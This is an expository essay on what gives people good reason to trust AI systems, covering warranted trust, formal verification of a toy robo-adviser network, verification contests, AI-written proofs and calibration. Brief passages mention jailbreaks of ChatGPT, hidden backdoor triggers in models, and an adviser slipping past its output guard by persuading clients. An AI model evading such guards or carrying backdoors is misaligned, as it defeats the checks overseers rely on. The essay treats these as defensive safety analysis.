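# Formal specification and trust in AI systems: what gives people good reason to trust them, and what they respond to

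## What it means to trust an AI system with good reason

People rely on AI systems that they cannot inspect, including systems that read medical scans, score loan applications and invest savings. Researchers study why people trust these systems and when they have good reason to. Much of this research grew out of human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and it now also draws on psychology, philosophy and computer science. In formal specification, which comes from a different tradition, computer scientists write down what a system must do in a language precise enough for a machine to check, and then try to prove that the system does it. Such a proof seems like the best possible reason to trust a system, but whether it is depends on what trust is, what the proof covers and how much of it ordinary people can understand.

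A robo-adviser, for example, is a program that asks a client about her finances and appetite for risk, then recommends or makes investments without a human adviser. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) chose it as their test case in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*. The client hands over money, usually cannot judge the algorithm, and may not learn for years whether the advice was good.

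### Trust, reliance and reliability

Much of the current vocabulary goes back to *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of how people use autopilots, factory controllers and similar machines. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable, meaning she stands to lose something. The agent can be a person or a machine. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), writing about trust inside organisations, put more weight on vulnerability. They define trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because one expects that party to do something that matters. Lee and See class this willingness as an intention and prefer to define trust as an attitude. The disagreement is small, and the two definitions combine into a workable one: trust is a person's willingness to be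 vulnerable to a system's behaviour because she expects it to do what it is meant to do.

A person relies on a system when she follows its advice, delegates a task to it or leaves its output unchecked. Lee and See distinguish this behaviour from trust because it also depends on other things. An operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because he has no time to engage it. A client who half distrusts a robo-adviser may still accept all its recommendations because she has no time to compare funds. Counting accepted recommendations therefore measures reliance, and anyone who claims that this reliance reflects trust has to argue for it separately.

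Trustworthiness is a system's actual capacity to do what a person trusts it to do. Reliability is the narrower matter of how often a system does what it should under stated conditions. If a robo-adviser gave suitable advice to 99% of last year's clients, it is 99% reliable for clients like them. Whether it is trustworthy for a recently widowed client with a large lump sum and no income depends on how closely her case resembles theirs.

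People can trust automated systems too much or too little. Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also describe paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. When a system gives advice, the corresponding errors are overreliance (following the system when it is wrong) and underreliance (rejecting it when it is right).

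Lee and See draw ideal trust as a diagonal line on a chart, with trust rising in step with capability. In their terms, trust has poor resolution if it barely changes between a bad system and an excellent one. It has poor specificity if a person trusts or distrusts a whole system even though its parts differ, as when a customer trusts everything in a banking app because the budgeting tool works well. A good match between trust and capability is usually called "calibrated" or "appropriate" trust, but the field has never agreed on what these terms mean. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) reviewed work from 2012 to June 2022 in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* and found no single definition.

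### Trust in a contract

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg (2021) try to make these ideas more precise for AI, starting with vulnerability. A person can trust a system only if she sees that it could do something bad for her but is not certain to. A client who tries out a robo-adviser with play money risks nothing, so the question of trust does not arise. This view is awkward for their own field because it implies that experiments simply asking people whether they trust a model on some trivial task measure neither trust nor trustworthiness.

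They next claim that all trust in AI is trust in a contract, meaning a particular behaviour that a person trusts a system to deliver, whether it is written down or merely assumed. They support this with the example of a model that classifies cases into two groups and is right half the time, no better than chance. Nobody would trust it to be correct. But suppose an explanation shows that it is right on, say, 90% of one kind of case and 10% of another. Its overall accuracy is still 50%, yet a user who knows this can trust it on the first kind of case. She is trusting a more specific behaviour than the model's general performance.

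A robo-adviser's client might trust it to keep her data private, to keep her out of risky funds or to beat inflation. The same system can be good at one of these and bad at another, so whether it is trustworthy depends on the contract. Unwritten contracts cause particular trouble. For example, a client may assume that the adviser searches the whole market when the firm built it to choose among its own funds. Jacovi and colleagues ask developers to state their contracts openly for this reason.

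### Matching by luck

Trust and trustworthiness can each exist without the other. Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Their test is whether the person's trust would change if the system's ability to keep the contract changed. If it would, the trust is warranted; otherwise, it is unwarranted.

Trust in an AI system can match the system's reliability and still be unwarranted. A client might trust her robo-adviser to keep her out of risky funds because the app looks expensive and runs smoothly. The adviser happens to be very good, and in ten years it never puts her into the wrong fund. Her trust is still unwarranted, because she would have trusted the adviser just as much if an engineer had swapped in a faulty model behind the same screens on the first day.

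The case adapts an example from Jacovi and colleagues, who also explain why the mistake is so natural. A firm with a large budget tends to produce both a polished interface and a good model, so polish is weak evidence of a good model. This does not make the test too strict, because a firm can buy polish without a good model, and a client who relies on polish has no protection against a firm that does.

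The test applies to distrust as well. If a system cannot keep a contract, a user who distrusts it for that reason is better off, since she can still use it for what it does well. The definition classes trust as either warranted or unwarranted, but Jacovi and colleagues also propose an experiment that treats warrant as a matter of degree. Researchers measure people's trust, make the system better or worse, and measure trust again. The size of the shift indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

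### Whether a machine can be trusted at all

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to talk of trusting AI systems. They distinguish trust from reliance, which is merely counting on something, as one counts on a stool to hold one's weight. If the stool breaks, the sitter may be hurt and annoyed, but she has not been betrayed. Trust seems to involve more. The philosopher Annette Baier, in her lectures *Trust*, takes it to include a belief in the other's goodwill as well as their competence.

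Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, makes the fullest case for the objection. He accepts that AI can meet several of the usual conditions for trust, since it can be competent and people can have confidence in it and be vulnerable to what it does. But he argues that it cannot betray anyone, because it bears nobody goodwill and nobody can hold it responsible for letting them down. AI does qualify under the "rational" account, which treats trust as just a prediction that the other party will perform, but Ryan replies that this account describes reliance rather than trust. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* reaches the same conclusion about systems used in the clinic. *Keep Trusting* quotes Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the expert group behind the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI, as calling the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense".

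The usual reply draws on the philosopher Katherine Hawley. According to Metapsychology's review of her book *How To Be Trustworthy*, she rejects the view that good motives distinguish trust from reliance. On her account, to trust someone is to rely on them to meet a commitment. This fits ordinary life fairly well, since a passenger trusts the train driver to stop at red signals without supposing that the driver wishes her well. Tallant (2017) took up Hawley's account in *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust*, and Jacovi and colleagues drew their "contractual trust" from Hawley and Tallant.

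This answers the point about goodwill but not all of Ryan's case, because somebody has to make a commitment, and the firm that sells a robo-adviser has made one while the robo-adviser itself has not. Jacovi and colleagues more or less concede this. They deny that AI has real intent, and they like the word "contract" partly because it implies an obligation on the developer. On this reading, "I trust the adviser" means that the client counts on the system to do what its makers must answer for. That also meets Ryan's most serious worry, that talk of trustworthy machines lets companies evade their responsibilities. Jacovi and colleagues also speak of trust because people attribute intentions to AI, which they say makes "reliance" too thin a word. This reason is less convincing, since Ryan wants to discourage that very habit. Anyone who sides with him can replace "warranted trust" with "well-founded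 confidence" and lose little, since the causal test works the same way under either name.

### A rule for the robo-adviser

A contract that exists only in a client's head gives nobody anything to prove. A formal specification is a statement of required behaviour in a language precise enough for a machine to check. Tausch and colleagues offer one for a robo-adviser, and its core is a single line:

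*for all x, RiskAverse(x) → LowRisk(f(x))*

Here *x* stands for anything a client could enter, *f(x)* for the portfolio the adviser recommends in response, and the arrow for "implies". The formula means that the adviser recommends a low-risk portfolio to any client who is averse to risk, whatever else she enters. Their full rule also allows riskier portfolios for clients who say they are comfortable with risk.

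Testing is the common way to check such a rule. The firm runs the adviser on made-up or past clients and examines the output. But the rule must hold "for all x", and a questionnaire with 20 questions and five possible answers to each allows about 95 trillion different clients. A firm that tests a million of them has covered roughly one in 95 million. Even if every test passes, the firm can only infer how the adviser treats the rest.

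Verification means showing that the system meets its specification, here for every possible input. In the technique that Tausch and colleagues describe, engineers translate both the neural network and the rule into one logical formula and give it to a solver, a program that determines whether the formula holds for every *x*. In effect, the solver searches for a client for whom *RiskAverse(x)* is true and *LowRisk(f(x))* is false. If it establishes that no such client can exist, it has proved that the system meets the rule. If it finds one, it returns that client as a counterexample, which gives the engineers a specific fault to repair. The client might be a 71-year-old who asked for safety, entered an unusually large sum and got a portfolio of small technology shares.

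Tausch and colleagues credit this method with "an absolute level of reliability", but that is true only of the rule itself. A verified adviser may still choose low-risk portfolios with ruinous fees, or leak its clients' data.

Validation is the further task of showing that the specification, or the system, is what users need. A solver cannot do this, because the formula does not state what users need. To make the rule checkable, somebody has to define *RiskAverse*, perhaps as a questionnaire score below 30. A client who could not survive the loss of her savings might answer casually and score 45. The rule would then not cover her, and the adviser could put her into volatile shares without invalidating the proof.

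Much smaller mistakes can have the same effect. Suppose someone joins the two halves of the full rule with an "and" but leaves out the brackets. By the usual conventions of logic, the "and" binds more tightly than the arrows, which changes the rule. An adviser that puts every client into high-risk funds, including the cautious ones, satisfies the changed rule, so a solver would certify that adviser as correct.

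### How people judge what they cannot see

People can't observe an AI system's trustworthiness directly, so they judge it from things like a logo, an app, a friend's opinion or a percentage on a screen. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) presents the Trustworthiness Assessment Model to explain how they do this. The model borrows from psychological work on how people judge one another's characters. People can't see extraversion, for example, but they infer it when someone is talkative and wears bright clothes. In the same way, users form a view of a system's trustworthiness, called its perceived trustworthiness, from cues. A cue is any piece of information that a person uses to judge how trustworthy a system is.

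How closely perceived trustworthiness matches actual trustworthiness depends on four things. A cue has to be relevant, meaning that it is actually associated with trustworthiness, and it has to be available to the person. She then has to notice it, and to interpret and weigh it properly. A failure at any of these points distorts her judgement. The quality of a robo-adviser's training data is highly relevant, but the client generally has no access to it. If the firm publishes the details behind a faint link at the foot of the page, they are available but she misses them. If she finds an accuracy figure, she may disregard it because she received two bad recommendations last month. Schlicker and colleagues cite experiments in which a handful of personal experiences outweighed the results of large-scale tests.

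They also make actual trustworthiness relative to the person. Suppose a person with light skin and a person with dark skin both require a skin-cancer detector to be right at least 90% of the time, and it is right 95% of the time on light skin and 80% on dark skin. The detector is trustworthy for the first person but not the second. This fits the idea of a contract, since each person trusts the system to be right about their own skin.

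The model distinguishes having good reasons from reaching a correct conclusion. A client may sensibly use every cue she has and still be wrong because the cue that would have revealed the fault never reached her. Schlicker and colleagues call her assessment justified but inaccurate. She needs better information, while the client with the handsome app, who was right for a bad reason, needs to stop judging the app by how its screens look.

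The paper that proposes this model is theoretical and reports no experiment. Schlicker, Lechner and colleagues have since used the model to study how people judge one kind of AI system. Trust ranged from none to complete, and much of it was conditional. People had different standards and noticed different cues, and the involvement of third parties in developing and testing the system mattered a lot to them.

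Third parties matter because people receive many cues about a system second-hand. A developer assesses the system and publishes figures, a certifier reads the figures and issues a label, a bank sees the label and buys the product, and a customer sees that the bank uses it. Each of them judges by their own standards, but a customer who reads "trustworthy AI" on a label may assume that the certifier shares hers and may not investigate further.

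Tausch and colleagues admit that a mathematical proof is as opaque to most people as the AI system itself. The robo-adviser's client would not understand a solver's output. She sees only a statement on the website that the adviser is formally verified, which is a second-hand cue, much like a seal. Under the causal test, her trust is warranted only if a failed proof would have forced the firm to remove the statement or prevented the firm from posting it. Whether people respond to such a statement at all is a separate question, which Tausch and colleagues tested in an experiment.

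### Four grounds for trust

There are four proposed grounds for trusting a system that its user cannot inspect. The first is mathematical proof that the system meets a written specification for every input the specification covers. The second is a record of how often the system is right on cases like the user's, together with an honest statement of how uncertain that record, or any single answer, is. The third is the user's own ability to check what the system does, catch its mistakes and correct them. The fourth is certification by competent outsiders who have examined the system and would have refused approval if it had fallen short.

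## The case for resting trust on proof

The argument for proof starts from a limit of testing. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra described it in 1969, and *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (2025) still quotes him: "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs."

For many products, most firms can live with a fault that affects one customer in ten million. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that AI is different because people attack it. An attacker looks for the rare input that makes the system fail and then uses it repeatedly, so the fault's rarity does not protect users. Testers spent months on ChatGPT before its release, but users got round its safety precautions within a day. Someone could also plant a backdoor in a model, so that a hidden trigger causes bad behaviour, and make it cryptographically hard to detect for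 anyone who doesn't know the trigger.

Test results also apply only to conditions like those tested. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But other drivers may get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, and the estimate would then be based on outdated traffic conditions.

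They also cite bridge engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of structures has since brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. This example doesn't fully support their case for proof, because bridge engineers achieved that rate with theory and generous safety margins, without having to prove theorems about each bridge.

### What a proof is about

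In *Trustworthy AI*, Wing (2020) presents the remedy under the heading "Verify, to Trust". She writes the claim to be proved as *M ⊨ P*, meaning that system *M* satisfies property *P*. The property begins with "for all", like the rule for the robo-adviser. Intel, Microsoft and Amazon already prove such claims about conventional hardware and software.

Proof does well on the causal test for warranted trust. If an engineer swaps in a faulty model behind the same interface, the verifier can no longer prove the rule, and a client whose trust depends on the proof has a reason to withdraw that trust. This works only if somebody reruns the verifier whenever the model changes. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) counts this among the main difficulties, because some systems continue to change as they learn.

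A verifier takes three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to be proved. The environment is often the hardest to model. For a device driver, engineers can let the environment do anything within broad limits and still get a proof. If they do the same for a car in rush-hour traffic, the verifier reports many collisions that would not happen in real traffic. They need narrower assumptions about other drivers, and the proof then depends on those assumptions.

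Machine learning raises the further question of what "for all" should range over. Developers build a model for the data that the real world produces, so Wing does not want a proof that covers every conceivable dataset. She therefore adds the data to the claim and writes *D, M ⊨ P*. A recruiting tool that is fair to one population of applicants should be fair to similar populations in future, but somebody has to define "similar" before anyone can prove this. Wing recognises that the definition may just repeat the assumptions used to build the model. She suggests checking *D* separately with statistical tools, which means that part of the case for proof rests on measurement. She also accepts that people can verify only the properties they can formalise, and that transparency and ethics may never be among them.

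Dalrymple and colleagues want to go further and prove things about what happens after a system acts. The rule that cautious clients get low-risk portfolios concerns only inputs and outputs, but a rule that no cautious client loses more than a tenth of her savings in a year concerns outcomes, and proving it requires a mathematical account of how markets move. Their proposal, "guaranteed safe AI", therefore has three parts. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

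One objection is that the world is too complicated to model. Proponents of proof answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and a footnote in their paper shows how. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, and a proof covers *n* steps. The system then keeps to its specification with probability at least *(1 − ε)ⁿ*. Over a thousand steps, that is 99.9% if *ε* is one in a million, but 37% if *ε* is one in a thousand, which is too low to be a guarantee. The formula accounts for error in the model, but someone still has to supply a value for *ε*.

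They also reply that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model only makes them explicit. This is true, but a car that drives a million real miles encounters things its engineers never thought of, while a world model contains only what a person or learning algorithm put into it. Finally, they reply that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably must be working in a world predictable enough to model. Even if so, people might not be able to read and audit the model. They say that an accurate model of human behaviour may not be interpretable, and suggest modelling people as free to do anything within a set of possible behaviours, an approach that produced spurious collisions for Seshia and colleagues.

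### Verifying a small network

A solver can analyze a neural network because the network is a sequence of simple arithmetic operations. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed function to it. A common choice is ReLU, defined as *ReLU(z) = max(0, z)*, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU unit is called active when its weighted sum is positive.

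Take a toy robo-adviser that asks two questions. Let *x* be the client's score on a risk questionnaire, divided by 100, and let *y* be how long she can leave the money invested, from 0 (she needs it now) to 1 (several decades). The rule covers cautious clients, who score 30 or less, so *x* lies in [0, 0.3] and *y* in [0, 1]. The network has two units, and their sum *f* is the share of her money that goes into risky assets:

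*h1 = ReLU(x − 0.5y + 0.2)*

*h2 = ReLU(0.5y − x)*

*f = h1 + h2*

The firm wants to prove that *f ≤ 0.6* for every cautious client. The verifier rewrites the network as constraints. For the first unit, *h1* must be at least 0, at least *x − 0.5y + 0.2*, and equal to one of the two. The verifier then adds the negation of the rule, *f > 0.6*, and looks for values of *x*, *y*, *h1* and *h2* that satisfy all the constraints. Any such values describe a cautious client for whom the rule fails. If none exist, the rule holds.

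The quickest way to show that none exist is to bound the outputs. The sum inside *h1* is at most 0.5, reached when *x* = 0.3 and *y* = 0. The sum inside *h2* is also at most 0.5, reached when *x* = 0 and *y* = 1. Adding the two gives *f ≤ 1.0*. This bound is correct but too loose to prove *f ≤ 0.6*, because it adds the two units' worst cases, and no single client produces both.

The verifier can do better by splitting the problem into cases according to which units are active. In each case the network is a linear formula, and its maximum is easy to find.

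| Active units | Formula for *f* | Largest value of *f* |
|---|---|---|
| *h1* only | *x − 0.5y + 0.2* | 0.5, at *x* = 0.3, *y* = 0 |
| *h2* only | *0.5y − x* | 0.5, at *x* = 0, *y* = 1 |
| both | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| neither | no client fits this case | none |

The last case is empty because it would require *0.5y* to be at most *x* and also at least *x + 0.2*. The true maximum is therefore 0.5, which proves *f ≤ 0.6*.

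Suppose the firm now tightens the limit to 0.4. The property *f ≤ 0.4* fails, and the verifier can return *x* = 0.3, *y* = 0 as a counterexample. This client is cautious and needs her money straight away, but the adviser puts half of it into risky assets.

Random testing might have caught this. If clients' answers are spread evenly over the allowed range, one client in 15 breaks the 0.4 limit, and ten random tests would miss the fault about half the time. A limit of 0.49 also fails, but only one client in 1,500 breaks it, so a thousand random tests would miss the fault about half the time. The verifier does the same small amount of work for either limit.

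Two units give four cases, but 300 units give 2³⁰⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no verifier can check them all. Verifiers instead compute bounds first and split into cases only where the bounds don't settle the question, a method known as branch and bound. The strongest tools also use better bounds than the intervals above. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the yearly contest for these tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, bounds each unit with linear functions and adjusts their slopes to tighten the result. Unlike intervals, linear functions can represent the fact that two units depend on the same inputs.

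### What the verifier's answer is worth

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. Interval bounds alone are sound but incomplete: they never certify a false limit for the toy adviser, but they cannot prove or disprove a limit of 0.6. Splitting into cases makes the method complete. SuperSimple, a tool in the 2026 contest, is deliberately incomplete. It searches for a counterexample, then tries a quick bound, and returns "unknown" if neither works, so the user gets fewer answers but isn't misled.

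An unsound tool is worse, because it can report a faulty system as safe. SobolBox, another entrant, samples a network's outputs, searches near the extremes and reports that a property holds if the range it found contains no violation. Its developer describes these results as high-confidence but unsound, since the true range may be wider than the one it found. A client who read "verified" on a firm's website could not know whether the firm had used a sound tool.

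Probabilistic guarantees lie between these. NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, offers one through conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a sample of cases to bound how often new cases of the same kind will fall outside a range. Its developers say this scales better to large networks than their exact methods. For the toy adviser, such a guarantee might be that at most one client in a thousand gets a risky share above 0.49. This is true if clients' answers are spread evenly. The guarantee is much less informative if they are not, and an attacker would target the exceptions.

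Dalrymple and colleagues also accept some probabilistic guarantees. They rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, with informal testing near the bottom and a proof short enough for people to read at the top. Strong guarantees begin at level 8, where a tool can report how much of the range of possible behaviour it has not covered. Level 9 requires a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, and an ordinary formal proof is the special case in which that limit is zero.

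Even a sound verification method usually proves a property of an idealised network, one that computes with exact arithmetic. Computers round at every step, so a property that only just holds in the proof can fail when the network runs. Ladner and colleagues tightened the contest's rules on this in 2026. Earlier contests had accepted counterexamples that broke the property only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could "refute" it, and both could count as correct. Under the new rules, such a borderline counterexample no longer counts against a proof. The organisers call this a compromise, because the reference program they use to judge the cases also rounds.

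### How far verification reaches

In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) counted eight teams and 25 benchmarks, each a set of related verification problems. In 2026, the contest grew to eleven teams and 30 benchmarks, with 3,618 problems in total. The networks range from about 100 to 138 million parameters, the numbers that a network learns in training.

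| Benchmark, as Ladner and colleagues describe it | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of a small controller (LSNC-ReLU) | 275 | 6 |
| Collision detection (Acas XU) | 13,000 | 5 |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 |
| Malware classification (MalBeWare) | 102,000 to 1.5 million | about 4,000 |
| Image classification (tinyimagenet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| Image classification (VGGNet16) | 138 million | about 150,000 |

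Researchers attempt the problems in the contest, but some problems may not be solved by any tool, and tools do run out of time. The 18 problems about VGGNet16 share a time limit of six hours, or about 20 minutes each, and a tool that times out on a problem scores nothing for it.

The kind of property matters as much as the size of the network. For image classifiers, the usual property is local robustness, which means that the network gives the same label as long as no pixel in a given picture changes by more than some small amount. This property is useful. Wing cites a classifier that stopped recognising a stop sign after someone added graffiti to it, and another that called a harmless skin lesion malignant after researchers added noise to the image. But each proof covers only one picture and small changes to it. A firm that proves local robustness for a hundred pictures is still relying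 on a sample, which is the weakness that proof was meant to remove. The label can also be wrong even when the network is robust.

Proof is more impressive for networks with a handful of inputs, where "for all" can cover a whole range of situations, as it did for the toy adviser. The properties are also getting richer. In 2026 the contest adopted a new version of its specification language, which can express properties that compare a network's answers to two different inputs. The toy adviser shows why this is useful. A client with decades to invest (*y* = 1) and a score of 0 gets a risky share of 0.5. If she says she is more comfortable with risk, raising her score to 30, her share falls to 0.2. No sensible adviser works this way, but the proof that *f ≤ 0.6* still holds, and only a property that compares two clients would expose the fault.

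All of this is far from the systems that people argue about most. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as the largest network in the contest. Size is one obstacle, and another is that nobody has a formula for "gives good advice".

A verifier can itself produce false proofs, whether people or an AI system wrote its code. Vibecheck, which took second place in the 2026 contest, was built in two months with Claude Code, an AI system that writes software. To discourage false answers, the contest gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, but the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. If a tool claims a violation, it must supply the offending input, which the organisers run through the network. If it claims a proof, it gets the points unless a rival produces a valid counterexample, so a false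 proof that no rival catches counts as correct.

### What proofs now cost

For conventional software, formal proof is a better answer to this problem, though until recently a laborious one. In a proof assistant such as Isabelle, Rocq or Lean, a person writes a proof in a formal language and a small program called the kernel checks every step, so the user has to trust the kernel but not whoever wrote the proof. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) contrasts proof assistants with tools like Dafny and Verus, where the programmer adds specifications and annotations to the code and a solver works out the rest.

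Formal verification used to take enormous labour. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), seL4, the verified core of an operating system, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, or about 435 lines of code per person per year. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives a proof-to-code ratio of eight to one for CompCert, a verified compiler.

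Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that AI would change this, because writing proofs is one of the few jobs in which a language model's hallucinations do no harm. If the model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model tries again. At about the same time, *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025), a newsletter, reported tests in which off-the-shelf language models tried to write programs and prove them correct. They succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, though the tasks differed, so the figures are not a fair comparison of the languages. On an older Dafny test, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

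Progress was then faster than most people expected. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (August 2026) reports building a system in layers, from an application down to a chip design ready for manufacture, with AI doing much of the work and a stated grade of verification for each layer. It took one person, a specialist in formal methods, five weeks. The paper does not claim that others could repeat this.

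Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its researchers, working with the verification company Theorem, had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in the compiled code that a processor runs. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software"), Claude turned the libraries' existing automated tests into specifications, then proved that 239 entry points, the places where other programs call the libraries, would not crash under stated conditions. Rocq checked the proofs. The work also exposed bugs that tests had missed for years, including one that needed an input of about 64 megabytes to trigger it. These are Anthropic's claims about its own product, although a proof that Rocq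 accepts does not depend on Anthropic's word. The proofs cover single-threaded programs on one type of processor in a simplified model of Linux.

Mathematicians already rely on such proofs. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that Claude turned the known proof of the theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, a job Anthropic had expected to take years. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers. No human can read that much, so mathematicians depend on Lean's kernel, the program that checks each proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the kernel has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and the same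 bug is unlikely to be in all of them. The non-profit that develops Lean ran its checker and declared "full confidence" in the result.

Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers, told the Associated Press (*Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, 2026) that he did not yet understand the proof, but that the computer checks proofs far more strictly than he does. He has good reason to believe the theorem, though he cannot explain why it is true. His position fits the argument by Dalrymple and colleagues that people need not understand a proof if they understand the checker, which can be a few hundred lines long.

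Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that somebody must still specify how software should behave before an AI system can prove that it does, and that designers cannot anticipate everything. Anthropic avoided much of this work by starting from existing tests and from a property, not crashing, that nearly everyone wants. Claude's proofs were about ordinary programs and numbers, not about Claude itself.

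### Enclosing a model that nobody can verify

No verifier can handle the systems that people most need to trust, but defenders of proof reply that the proof does not have to cover the model. Seshia and colleagues say that it may be unnecessary to formally specify the behaviour of a learned component, and that engineers should specify the whole system instead. Nobody can write a formula for recognising a pedestrian, but the rule "keep a minimum distance from every object while moving" is easy to state without mentioning the neural network.

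The toy adviser shows how much this can achieve. Suppose the firm leaves the network unchanged and adds one line of code after it that replaces *f* with *min(f, 0.4)* for cautious clients. The entire proof is that the smaller of two numbers, one of which is 0.4, cannot exceed 0.4. It would still hold if *f* came from a network with a trillion parameters. The client who needed her money straight away now gets a risky share of 0.4 instead of 0.5.

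A second design makes the model supply evidence along with its answer. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a language model that translates a program from one programming language into another. The model also has to prove that the two programs do the same thing, and a small checker rejects any translation without a valid proof. It makes no difference how the model works or whether it tried to cheat. This design benefits most from proofs getting easier to produce, because machines are becoming able to write proofs that would once have taken experts years for each program.

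A car can't wait for a proof at every bend, so Seshia and colleagues propose a runtime monitor, a program that watches the system while it runs. At the design stage, engineers find assumptions about the environment that are enough to guarantee the property, such as that the sensors see at least 50 metres and that no nearby vehicle brakes harder than some limit. The monitor checks that these assumptions still hold, and when one fails, a simpler backup takes over. They cite Simplex, a design that pairs a complex, error-prone module with a formally verified safe backup. In the version Dalrymple and colleagues sketch, the backup keeps to a smaller set of core safety rules and acts before the assumptions fail.

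The reply is good, and for some products it may be enough, but it assumes, among other things, that the guard can tell a good output from a bad one. For a portfolio, the guard needs a list of which funds count as risky, and the guarantee is only as good as that list. For the car, the guard needs sensors, and it can misjudge the distance to a lorry for the same reasons that the main system can. Seshia and colleagues said their own early work had found assumptions suitable for monitoring only "in simple cases".

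The system also needs a safe backup. Cutting a risky share to 0.4 harms few clients, but a car that stops dead on a motorway may cause the crash its designers wanted to avoid. So engineers also have to prove that the backup can take over from every situation the monitor allows the car to get into.

The guard must also cover every route by which the system can affect the world. An adviser that only fills in portfolios has one route. If the firm also lets it write to clients, it can recommend a cautious portfolio through the guard and then persuade the client to buy technology shares elsewhere. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with narrow devices that have one obvious route, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. More general systems have more routes, which makes this assumption harder to meet.

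Harmful advice is the hardest case, because the guard would need a definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues consider specifications that use logic at the top level and neural networks underneath to recognise concepts that nobody can define. A guard of this kind could provably block every message that its classifier labels harmful. But the classifier is a neural network, and nobody can verify that it matches the meaning of "harmful", so people can only measure how often it is right.

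## The case for resting trust on measured performance and stated uncertainty

A proof that a robo-adviser never puts more than 60% of a cautious client's money into risky assets leaves out most of what the client wants to know, such as how often the system's advice suits people like her and whether hers is one of the cases it tends to get wrong. Nobody can derive this from a formula, but a firm can find it out by counting how often the advice has suited different kinds of clients.

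Counting a system's correct answers works for systems of any size and for tasks nobody can formalise. No formula defines a melanoma, but a pathologist can examine a biopsy and tell whether a program named the right disease. The measured accuracy has a margin of error, which shrinks as more cases are checked. If the program is right on 90 of 100 randomly chosen cases, the usual 95% interval for its true accuracy runs from about 83% to 94%. If it is right on 900 of 1,000, the interval runs from about 88% to 92%. Counting also does fairly well on the causal test for warranted trust, because a firm that keeps counting will notice if the model gets worse, though only after some customers have had bad advice.

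A patient can't tell from the program's overall error rate whether to believe it about her own skin. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) compares two models that are both right 90% of the time. One is as confident in its mistakes as in its correct answers. The other is less confident when it is wrong, so its users know which answers to check.

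### Calibrated confidence

A system's confidence is calibrated if its stated probabilities match frequencies, so that answers given at 80% are right 80% of the time. Suppose a program diagnoses 1,000 skin lesions and attaches a confidence to each diagnosis:

| Stated confidence | Lesions | Correct diagnoses | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 450 | 90% | 5 points |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 10 points |
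| 60% | 200 | 120 | 60% | 0 points |

The program is right 78% of the time, but its average confidence is 83.5%. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each group weighted by its share of the cases:

*ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|*

Here *nₘ* is the number of cases in group *m*, *N* is the total, and *accₘ* and *confₘ* are the group's accuracy and average confidence. For this program, ECE is 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 0, or 5.5 percentage points.

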